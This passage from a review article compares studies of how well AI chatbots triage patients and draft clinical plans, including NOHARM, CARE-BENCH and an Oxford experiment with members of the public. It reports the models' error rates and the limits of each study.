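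They then repeated the experiment with the 60 vignettes that Ramaswamy and colleagues had released, and withdrew that general claim. They tested six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also asked an AI to rewrite each vignette in the style of a patient's message without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

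| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

With the exact original prompt, the six newer models under-triaged the emergency in 8 of 48 responses, or 17%. All eight concerned the asthma patient in the version without objective findings. This rate is not comparable with the 52% for ChatGPT Health, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran only one of the 16 variants, in which the patient was a white man with no obstacle to care and no misleading remark. In that variant, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one emergency out of four, too small a sample to distinguish its rate from 17%. On all 60 vignettes, ChatGPT Health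 had scored 80.0%, nearly the same as the newer models' 81.8%.

When the prompt included the asthma patient's test results, all 12 responses from the six newer models sent him to the emergency department, compared with only 3 of 16 from ChatGPT Health. This difference looks real, since the instructions were the same and cannot explain it. ChatGPT Health had a weakness with this patient in January, however the format affected the other scores.

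### Why free text did not rescue the models

The under-triage rate tripled to 50% when the six models read a patient-style message and replied in their own words instead of choosing a letter. The rate should have fallen if the letter format had been concealing good advice, but part of the increase came from how the researchers converted the replies back into letters.

When the man with diabetes described only his symptoms, the models typically told him that this looked like ketoacidosis and that he should check his glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not take them. The scale has no level for same-day care between C, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and the emergency department. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it. They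 often scored such replies as C, which counted as under-triage. Every free-text miss in the four emergency vignettes was a C.

When the same models read the same message but could reply only with a letter, they chose the emergency department for this patient in all 12 responses. They reduced a conditional plan to its more urgent option, whereas the judges had often reduced it to the less urgent one. In the researchers' own asthma case, some of the models had chosen the less urgent option. An answer format can therefore raise or lower a score.

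This does not prove that the advice was safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that they collected a fresh response for each format, so the advice itself may have differed between formats. The two AI judges also disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text replies. And people may follow a plan with several conditions less reliably than an instruction to go to hospital now.

The researchers asked a physician with emergency experience to review 24 of the models' answers, chosen to include many difficult ones. The physician gave 23 of them a safety rating and judged 20 clinically safe. Two of the answers were about the asthma and diabetes patients without test results, and the physician thought C was the appropriate level for both. Ramaswamy and colleagues, by contrast, write that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases ChatGPT Health missed. They are referring to patients with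 rising carbon dioxide and acid in the blood, which only the versions with test results reveal. The versions without results keep the emergency label even though they omit the evidence for it. They are also somewhat unrealistic, since a man who knows he has type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose meter at home.

One physician's view of a small sample does not outweigh three physicians' reading of the guidelines, but it does suggest that part of the measured failure is disagreement between doctors about what counts as an emergency. This applies at least to the case of an asthma patient who can still speak in full sentences, which accounts for most of the misses in both studies.

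### What a single message leaves out

Fraile Navarro and colleagues searched the 720 free-text replies for typical phrases. About 60% made the advice depend on information the model had not been given, such as a glucose reading, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. In ordinary use the patient would answer, and the advice would change. Their test, like the original, ended after the first reply, so it scored an opening question as a final decision. They propose answering the models' questions from a script and scoring the final advice, which they call the most important missing experiment in this field.

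Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) built *CARE-BENCH*, a benchmark that reveals each case in up to three stages, so that the model has only what the patient has disclosed so far. (Hua and Ayubcha also worked on the four-case test of patients' opening messages.) At each stage, one of four actions is right: asking for more information, advising self-care, recommending non-urgent care, or recommending urgent care. The team tested 11 models on 269 stages from 123 cases, once with the patient's words alone and once with a short added instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. GPT-5.5 then classified each reply under one of the four actions.

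In 74 of those stages, the patient had not yet said enough, and the right action was to ask for more information. The models did this as their main response only 19.0% of the time without the added instruction and 33.5% of the time with it. With or without it, their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment too early.

The models did better at the final stage, once the patient had disclosed everything. On the public half of the test cases, average accuracy was 46.5% over all stages and 59.2% at the final stage. With the instruction, these figures were 58.4% and 73.9%. Most vignettes resemble the final stage, so tests that use them probably overstate how well an assistant handles the start of a conversation.

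Of the 51 stages that called for urgent care, GPT-5.5 missed 15.7% without the instruction and 9.8% with it. Claude Opus 4.7's miss rate fell from 19.6% to 13.7%. But the instruction made some models worse. Claude Haiku 4.5's miss rate rose from 15.7% to 23.5%, and Gemini Flash Lite's from 5.9% to 19.6%. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 also recommended professional care in 56.9% of the stages that did not yet call for it, up from 43.1%. A short instruction is evidently not a reliable way to make models triage more safely.

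Models may have asked questions in more than 19.0% of replies, because many replies mixed questions with advice and the classifier had to choose one action for each. For example, when Hua and colleagues typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" into ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, the reply put its four questions at the very end, much like the reply to the vomiting message. They regard this as a failure, whereas Fraile Navarro and colleagues regard a similar mixture as a defensible opening. Which view is right depends on how much of the reply patients read and whether they answer the questions, and neither team tested that.

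The length limit may also have lowered the scores. Hua and colleagues cut replies off at roughly 225 words, which may have affected 14% of those given without the instruction, and a reply that is cut off loses any question at its end. The correct actions are also open to some doubt, because GPT-5.5 drafted the cases and labels. A doctoral student in public health screened the ones flagged as doubtful, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement. The patient reveals new facts at each stage regardless of what the model asks, so the benchmark cannot show whether a good question would have brought out the decisive fact.

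### How the patient's wording changes the advice

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested the effect of restoring the misleading remarks. They gave two models all 16 original variants of each of the asthma and diabetes cases, without test results. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time. For the man with diabetes, Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in all eight variants without a remark but in only one of the eight with a remark. For the man with asthma, it chose the emergency department in five of the eight variants without a remark and two of the eight with one.

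That effect is much larger than the one ChatGPT Health showed, and it appeared in a clear emergency rather than a borderline case. It also means the 17% came from the easiest versions of the cases, at least for Opus. Each variant ran once, without Opus's extended reasoning, so a repeat might give different numbers. But people do tell chatbots what their friends and relatives think, and a test that leaves out such remarks could miss a serious weakness.

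Tone can change the advice too. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite patients' descriptions to sound more emotional and colloquial, or more hesitant and anxious. Other versions swapped or removed the patient's gender. Five models and ten physicians then judged whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The researchers took the majority view of three physicians on the original version as the correct answer.

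On the original descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with that majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians did (90.5%). When the tone became more colourful, its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. Anxious language could be a symptom, so a change of tone might be medically relevant. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority decision had not changed. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 points across the four kinds of rewriting, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. This restriction somewhat favours the physicians, but it does not explain why the models' advice changed.

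Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. All five models are old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and newer ones may be more consistent. The comparison with physicians is still valuable because most triage tests lack one. Ramaswamy and colleagues had physicians decide the right answers, but no doctor took the test under the same conditions as ChatGPT Health. Nobody knows how many doctors, given only the written message about the man with asthma, would also have told him to wait until the next day.

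### Results for newer models

The most recent test, Xiao, Liao and colleagues' *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), used the chatbots' ordinary web interfaces, which are closer to what the public sees than the developer connections that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used. In July 2026, the researchers put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. They took 100 questions from public patient inquiries and wrote the other 50. The models answered in free text. Two respiratory physicians, who did not know which model wrote each reply, scored the answers on a five-level scale that includes same-day care.

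Fifty of the questions described emergencies that needed an ambulance or an immediate trip to hospital. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of them (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 11 (22%). In most of these errors, the model advised same-day care, which is one level too low. ChatGPT-5.5 made one under-triage error that was more serious than this, Gemini made three and Grok made five. The three models over-triaged only 5 to 7% of all questions, whereas ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 65% of its responses to non-urgent cases. The questions may explain part of the difference, since many of the low-risk ones asked about a condition or its treatment rather than whether to see a doctor.

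These rates are rough because the set included only 50 emergencies, and 4 misses in 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 19%. The published counts for the emergencies also do not add up to 50. ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable triage advice for 42 and under-triaged 4, which leaves 4 unaccounted for. These cannot be over-triage, because no level is more urgent, and unclear recommendations can explain at most 2, because ChatGPT-5.5 gave only 2 in the whole set. The counts for the other two models have similar gaps. It may be safer to use the share of emergencies without acceptable advice, which was 16% for ChatGPT-5.5, 28% for Gemini and 38% for Grok.

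Xiao and colleagues also recorded major safety errors, meaning mistakes that could change what a patient does and put them at risk of serious harm. These included missed emergencies, false reassurance, and unsupported advice about prescription drugs or oxygen. Such errors occurred in 3.3% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers, 6.0% of Gemini's and 10.0% of Grok's.

The researchers asked every question again about ten days later. In 9 of 150 cases, ChatGPT-5.5's advice changed enough to affect what a patient might do. The same happened in 16 cases with Gemini and 23 with Grok. Updates that the companies made in between could explain some of these changes. Either way, a patient who asks only once cannot tell whether the answer might have been different a week earlier. They did not reply when a model asked for more information, so this test too stopped at the first message.

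In psychiatric emergencies, the evidence is usually what the person says rather than a reading or a blood test. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4, mostly in March 2026. GPT-5.4 drafted 112 vignettes, one for each of four urgency levels in each of 28 combinations of illness and risk, and a psychiatrist checked them all. Each model received each vignette as a single message, typically over 500 words, containing everything needed for the decision.

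The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%, with a plausible range of 1.8% to 15.9%. The rate was 8.1% when the researchers counted as emergencies only the vignettes that at least 75% of a separate group of clinicians had rated that way. In the missed cases, much as with the asthma patient, the models often identified the danger but did not treat it as an emergency without a more familiar sign. They identified that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer keep themselves safe, but recommended care within 24 to 48 hours because there was no active suicidal intent or violence.

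Format made little difference here. When the researchers dropped the four levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the models missed 3.8% of emergencies. The long, complete messages may have prompted fewer conditional plans than the sparse asthma and diabetes cases did.

Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. The models did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting only 19.6% right, and four models got none right. Isaac Kohane of Harvard, who was not involved in the ChatGPT Health study, said in Mount Sinai's announcement of it that language models were "least safe at the clinical extremes". On psychiatric cases, however, they were most accurate for emergencies and least accurate for cases of intermediate urgency. Clinicians also agreed with one another less on those intermediate cases, so some of the errors may be matters of opinion.

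The models that missed the fewest emergencies tended to over-triage most. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the models mostly ranked the cases in a similar order but differed in how urgent a case had to seem before they moved it up a level. If so, a developer could reduce missed emergencies by lowering that threshold, but this would cause more needless visits, and the developer would have to decide how many to accept for each emergency caught. A company's newer models did not consistently recognise more emergencies than its older ones. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which also paid for the clinicians' ratings.

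None of these later tests used ChatGPT Health. The closest is the July test of ChatGPT-5.5 by Xiao and colleagues, but it covered only respiratory questions and used no connected medical records. Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a result for OpenEvidence, the AI tool for health professionals, on the vignettes by Ramaswamy and colleagues. It under-triaged 25% of the emergencies without objective findings and none of those with them, or 12.5% overall.

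OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) described GPT-5.5 Instant as a substantial step forward in health. In July the company said that every GPT-5.6 model outperformed GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, its test of difficult health tasks. OpenAI's health evaluations cover accuracy, communication and completeness as well as escalation, so a better overall score does not necessarily mean fewer missed emergencies. The Mount Sinai researchers plan to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health.

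## Tests on questions that doctors sent to specialists

Triage tests measure whether an assistant sends people to the right place in time, but a specialist also decides which tests to order, which drug to start and when to reassess the patient. The closest test of that judgement is the NOHARM benchmark, described in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). It was built from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Depending on the AI system, the advice could severely harm the patient in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. In most of the severe errors, the system left out something the patient needed.

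### How NOHARM scores a plan

The researchers started with 16,399 electronic consultations. Three physicians chose recent, clinically significant cases that had a specialist's reply and enough detail. Specialists then approved 100 of them, ten in each of ten specialties, including allergy and lung disease. A single specialist's objection excluded a case. In 61% of cases, the reviewers made minor changes to the recommendations or filled in missing details, so the benchmark is somewhat tidier than the original messages. A revised version from July 2026 adds 1,000 variants of the cases to test whether a system stays consistent when the presentation changes.

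To list what a doctor might do in each case, the team asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 possible actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action on a nine-point scale, which gave 12,747 ratings. A low score means the expected harm outweighs the benefit, and a high score means the reverse. The score also reflects how badly a wrong action (an error of commission) or the failure to take a right one (an error of omission) could harm the patient.

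Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with a simplified case, an uncomplicated urinary tract infection.

| Possible action | Specialists' view | If the plan includes it | If the plan leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the urine | Appropriate | No error | Omission |
| Start a first-line antibiotic | Appropriate | No error | Omission |
| Explain which symptoms mean the patient should return | Appropriate | No error | Omission |
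| Prescribe an opioid for the pain | Inappropriate | Commission | No error |
| Send the patient to an emergency department | Inappropriate | Commission | No error |

A plan that orders the urine test and the antibiotic but does not say when to return has one error of omission, even though it contains no false statement. The scoring does not penalize a plan for choosing a different but equally good antibiotic. It also does not penalize recommending an action that the specialists considered debatable, though a separate measure tracks how often a system does so.

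An error counts as severe only if all three raters considered it severe, which makes the severe-harm rates conservative. If two raters thought that leaving out the antibiotic could cause severe harm and the third thought moderate harm, the omission would count as moderate. The raters' scores fell within three neighbouring points on the scale for 95.5% of the actions classed as appropriate or inappropriate, but this excludes the uncertain actions, where more disagreement is likely.

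The systems write their plans as free text. Several AI judges then score each plan against the specialists' ratings, according to the instructions for the *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* from ARISE, the Stanford–Harvard research network that runs the benchmark. Language models proposed the list of actions, so it may lack a necessary step that none of them suggested.

### How often the advice could do severe harm

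The safest system made at least one severe error in 2.9% of cases, or roughly one in 34, and the least safe did so in 24.6%, or roughly one in four. These are rates of potential harm, since no patient received the advice.

Wu and colleagues found lower error rates for clinical tools that retrieve medical sources, such as guidelines, before answering. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) identifies the company's own tool, LiSA, as the system with the 2.9% rate. Phull (2026), Doximity's chief medical officer, writes in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that the company's tool outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on NOHARM, but does not give their error rates. Both companies sell these tools for clinical work, so the lowest rates are a poor guide to what the public gets from a general AI assistant.

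Other researchers have found the opposite ranking. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) challenged the idea that specialised tools are safer or more reliable. In the version published in Nature Medicine, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, according to TechTarget (*General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*). Spichak (*Generalist Versus Specialist*, 2026) reports that the result caused a heated debate. One reviewer accepted that general models score highly on standard benchmarks but saw "fundamental flaws" in the design of the first draft (Nature Medicine, *Peer Review File*, 2026).

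The two findings may be compatible, because knowing medicine and writing a complete plan are different skills. In the first version of NOHARM, from December 2025, the safety of models' plans did not correlate significantly with the models' scores on MedQA, a set of exam-style medical questions. Two general measures of AI ability did correlate with safety, but each explained less than half of the variation between models. Newer and larger models were not reliably safer. That version tested models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which companies have since replaced.

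### Why most severe errors are omissions

In the July version, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. Part of this comes from the benchmark's design. When Wu and colleagues had a program choose actions at random in the first version, omissions made up 63.9% of its severe errors, because many of the actions with the highest stakes were ones the patient needed. The real models' share in that version was 76.6%, about 13 percentage points higher than the random program's.

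Severe omissions were typically failures to order a test, which could delay a diagnosis. The better models did better mainly because they missed fewer tests and follow-up steps. Even so, the most complete system in the first version, an earlier release of LiSA, recommended every important action in only 67.1% of cases. The least complete, OpenAI's o3 mini, did so in 28.2%. An action counted as important if leaving it out could cause at least moderate harm.

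Omissions are also harder to notice than bad recommendations. A patient can ask a pharmacist about an opioid that the plan recommends, but nothing in the plan would prompt them to ask about a missing blood test. A doctor reviewing the plan has to think of the test on their own, which is much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

Telling a model to be cautious does not necessarily make it safer. Wu and colleagues measured what they call restraint, the tendency to recommend only clearly appropriate actions and avoid debatable ones. Safety was highest at moderate levels of restraint. GPT-5 was already quite restrained, and its plans became safer when the prompt encouraged it to recommend more. The same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe, because it already recommended freely. A company that tunes its assistant to give short, confident answers could therefore make it less safe, even if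 it seems more careful.

Safety did improve when the researchers passed one model's plan to one or two others with instructions to revise anything harmful. The five best teams of three scored 8 percentage points higher on safety than the five best single models, and mixing models from different companies worked better than using copies of one. A patient could imitate this by pasting one assistant's answer into another, but the test used instructions written for the purpose and a doctor's description of the case.

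### What the "do nothing" reference shows

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that always offers reassurance and never recommends tests or treatment. In the July version, this adviser could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the least safe AI system. Most of the potential harm in this test comes from inaction, so a system that refused to answer medical questions would not be safe by this measure. The researchers argue from this result that people should judge AI against the care available, which is also the basis of the argument from lack of access.

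However, the comparison with doing nothing depends on how severe errors are counted. In the first version, from December, the two weakest models, o4 mini and GPT-4o mini, each made about 40 severe errors over the 100 cases, while doing nothing produced 29. But the models' errors were concentrated in fewer patients, so they had fewer cases with at least one severe error. Doing nothing led to severe errors in about 29% of cases in that version, a lower rate than in the July version. Doing nothing is the same in both versions, so the benchmark must have changed, and error rates from the two are not comparable.

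The 37% is also not an estimate of what happens to patients who cannot get a specialist's opinion. These patients had a doctor who was worried enough to write to a specialist. Without an answer, that doctor would probably have ordered a test, started a treatment, asked a colleague or seen the patient again. The reference includes none of these steps, and the patient is told that all is well. It would be fairer to compare an AI assistant with the primary care doctor's own plan.

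The share would also differ in other groups of patients. The researchers chose clinically significant cases from problems that had already puzzled a doctor. Most people who ask a chatbot about a cough would recover without any action, so doing nothing would look far safer for them, and the harm from unnecessary tests would matter more. The raters considered only medical harm, not the cost of those tests.

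### Doctors with and without AI

In the first version, ten internal medicine physicians also worked through 30 of the cases, using web searches and medical reference works but no AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points above the physicians on safety, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points below them. Picking the best of 31 models after seeing the results somewhat overstates AI's advantage. The physicians were also generalists, and the answer key came largely from specialists, so the result does not show that any model could match a specialist.

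For the July version, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised crossover study, in which the same doctors work under different conditions in turn. It had three arms and 101 generalist physicians, who gave 606 responses. Physicians wrote modestly better plans with AI help than without it. But they often left out the AI's useful suggestions, and their AI-assisted plans scored below those of several AI systems working alone.

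A smaller study shows in more detail how this can happen. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They then saw the answers of an AI tool called CORA, with the sources it cited, and could change their own answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

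The published counts imply that CORA's own answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better by copying every answer. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 110 of 171 decisions. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48. So they made more errors by ignoring CORA's correct answers (61) than by adopting its wrong ones (17).

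The citations made the physicians more trusting in both situations. Physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 decisions when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. These groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with plausible sources may have been more plausible to begin with. Still, doctors who check an AI by looking at its references may feel surer than the references justify. This could also happen with the safest tools in NOHARM, which work by retrieving sources.

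Both studies weaken the claim that having a doctor review an AI's recommendations makes it safe. A doctor can discard a necessary recommendation as well as a dangerous one, so the quality of the final plan depends on how well the doctor tells them apart. The results give some support to Emanuel's view that a doctor who overrules a good AI often adds an error.

They are not a good reason to remove the doctor, though. In the dermatology study, the physicians resisted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers that could have misled them, and a patient alone would have far less knowledge to draw on. NOHARM also scores only what a plan states. A doctor may not write down routine steps they would take anyway, such as telling the patient when to return, whereas a language model tends to list everything. Outside the test, the doctor can also examine the patient and read the rest of the chart before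 deciding.

### Unsafe steps on the way to the right diagnosis

NOHARM assesses one plan per case, but a patient's care usually involves a series of decisions as results come in. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, published in November 2026, Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested AI systems on whole series of decisions. They used 96 admissions to a cardiology department in China, 96 cardiology admissions from a US hospital database, and 108 teaching cases from several specialties.

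The researchers replayed each case in stages. At each stage, a system saw only the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions, and had to recommend tests, treatment and where the patient should go next. An AI judge rated every decision for potential harm, from none to severe. Because such judges are unreliable at rating harm, three clinically trained annotators also rated each decision in a sample of 300 complete series, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. All results below are based on these human ratings.

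The systems' final diagnoses were often acceptable, but many followed an earlier decision that could cause moderate or severe harm. Among the series that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one such decision in the Chinese admissions, 76.2% in the US admissions and 39.6% in the teaching cases. A system might correctly name coronary artery disease at discharge after failing to recommend a drug against blood clots on the first day. As in NOHARM, omissions were the most common problem. Of the faults that the annotators recorded in the Chinese cases, 42% were failures to take an urgent action and 15% were settling on a diagnosis too early.

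Those averages include some small, weak models, and data restrictions prevented the researchers from running the strongest ones on the US records. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most advanced model they tested, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese admissions. It made a potentially unsafe decision in 35.2% of those admissions, which is well below the average. Each admission had nearly five decision points, so a modest risk at each one adds up over a stay.

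Chen and colleagues did not rate the decisions of the patients' real doctors, so we don't know whether a hospital team would do better or worse than 35.2%. The standard of harm is also unsettled. When ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions in a pilot, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on whether the potential harm was at least moderate. The AI judge rated half of all decisions potentially unsafe, while the clinicians put the share at 23.5%. This difference matters for NOHARM too because it also uses AI judges, although they work from a list of rated actions and do not have to judge the harm themselves.

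The same researchers tested whether supervision could correct the errors. They took 150 series up to the first mistake and continued each one with different kinds of feedback or none. Without feedback, the system fixed the error at the next stage 24.0% of the time. Telling it only that its decision had been rejected and that it should reconsider made almost no difference (24.8%). When the feedback explained the problem and gave the right action with a reason, the system fixed the error 73.6% of the time.

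Yet in 30.2% of the series with a full correction, the systems made a new, unrelated unsafe decision within two stages, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection and 16.0% after no feedback. The researchers suspect that the systems kept following a correction after new results had made it out of date. The annotators judged few of the corrections to be risky themselves. A doctor supervising such a system would need to explain each correction and then keep watching. Even with full corrections, only 39.6% of the series ended with the error fixed and no new danger.

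### Doctors wrote the questions

NOHARM is limited as evidence about patients mainly because doctors supplied the information. Before writing to a specialist, a primary care doctor takes a history, chooses the relevant findings and works out what to ask. One sample answer in the benchmark's instructions concerns a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and recommends an urgent allergy referral and withholding the next dose. A patient with this reaction might have typed only that they felt awful after their treatment.

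Electronic consultations depend heavily on that first message. *Asking the Right Questions* (2025) describes templates that Stanford's specialists wrote to show primary care doctors what to include. If trained doctors need these templates, patients will probably leave out more. The same system could therefore have a higher error rate when a patient uses it alone than it had in NOHARM.

The cases are also mostly puzzling but non-urgent problems from outpatient care, so a low error rate on them is weak evidence of how a system would handle a heart attack, or a simple complaint that no doctor would refer. The ratings reflect the habits of academic hospitals, which may order tests that a rural clinic cannot.

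Finally, the plans are instructions for a doctor. Someone with a urinary infection who receives a perfect plan from a chatbot still needs a laboratory to test the urine and a clinician to prescribe the antibiotic. A plan that recommends the test and the antibiotic receives full marks on NOHARM, whether or not the reader could get either.

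## Experiments in which members of the public use an assistant

The doctors who wrote the questions in NOHARM knew roughly what a specialist would need to know. Members of the public usually do not, and they have to decide for themselves what to do with the reply. In an experiment at Oxford, people who used a chatbot to work through a written case were no better at choosing where to seek care than people who mostly searched the web, and they were worse at naming what might be wrong. Google's SymptomAI study was more encouraging. When people described their own symptoms, the AI's diagnoses were fairly accurate, especially if it led the questioning. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Oxford team scored the conclusions people reached after the conversation, while the Google team scored what the AI wrote.

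### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, describe an experiment they ran with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site.

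Each participant worked through up to two of ten scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses. The medical conditions included a common cold, gallstones, pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage. Each scenario addressed the participant as the patient and included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to pick out the relevant ones. They then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

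Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors, who did not know that answer, listed the relevant conditions. A participant's response counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list. The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models, 60 times per model.

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
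| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts the control group's success rate at no more than about 48%. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had listed.

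The four groups did about equally badly at choosing where to seek care. Overall, 43% of choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to choose care that was not urgent enough. GPT-4o users chose slightly more urgent options on average than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Given the size of the groups, a large benefit from the chatbots is unlikely, but a benefit of a few percentage points is possible.

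The University of Oxford (2026) announced the study with the message that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". That may be true, but the experiment did not compare chatbots with physicians. It compared them mostly with web search, which makes it more relevant to the argument from lack of access. Someone who cannot see a doctor can usually still search the web, and a 2024 chatbot was no better for these participants. The British public also has a free and reliable health website, so web search may have been a stronger alternative to the chatbots than it would be elsewhere.

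### Where the right answer got lost

Participants lost information at two points, when they described the case and when they used the reply. Bean and colleagues studied the first by reading 30 randomly selected conversations, one for each pairing of a model with a scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information that the model needed. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, either because the model asked or without prompting.

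The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, describes a participant with the gallstones scenario who told the chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion. Andrew Bean, who led the study, told the newspaper that users should not have to write the perfect question and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do.

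The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. In two others, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete US telephone number and the Australian emergency number, which would not have helped someone in Britain.

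More of the loss came at the second point, between the model's replies and the participant's final answer. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, but at least half of those mentions never reached the final answer. Participants who used Command R+ named the fewest relevant conditions, although that model mentioned them most often. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a family doctor who worked on the study explains that participants did not always notice the relevant diagnosis or remember it when they answered.

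Participants may also have been unable to tell which suggestion was right. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. They would have done almost as well by picking at random from the conditions the model mentioned. Some narrowed the conversation with questions such as whether stress could be the cause. Two seem to have judged the advice by its manner, and one of them remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But others steered the conversation away from a model's mistake, and one held back some facts to test the model's suggestions.

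The scoring probably exaggerates the total loss, because an answer counted as correct if it had one match with the doctors' list. A model that listed several possibilities therefore had more chances to be right than a person who named one or two. This does not explain why the chatbot users did worse than the control group, since the same rule applied to both.

### Two messages about the same headache

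Two participants who read the haemorrhage scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. The Star reports that the first described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eye pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room, fluids, an over-the-counter painkiller, and seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse.

The second participant also mentioned the stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this participant to go to an emergency room or call an ambulance, because the cause could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

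Bean told the newspaper, "Very, very small words make very big differences." The words in this case described a sudden onset and unprecedented pain, which would make a big difference to a doctor too, so GPT-4o was right to treat the second message as more serious. The woman with the suitcase, in the example by Sivanathan and colleagues, left out these same details.

GPT-4o was wrong to reassure the first participant, though. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis even if it comes on gradually, so the message was enough to justify urgent care. GPT-4o could also have asked how the headache began, but it asked no questions. A real patient would have been lying in a dark room with a possible bleed around the brain, waiting to see whether the headache got worse.

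One pair of conversations cannot show how much of the difference came from those few words. The second participant also asked directly what to do, which may have prompted a firmer answer, and chatbots sometimes give different answers to the same message.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients gave the wrong forecast

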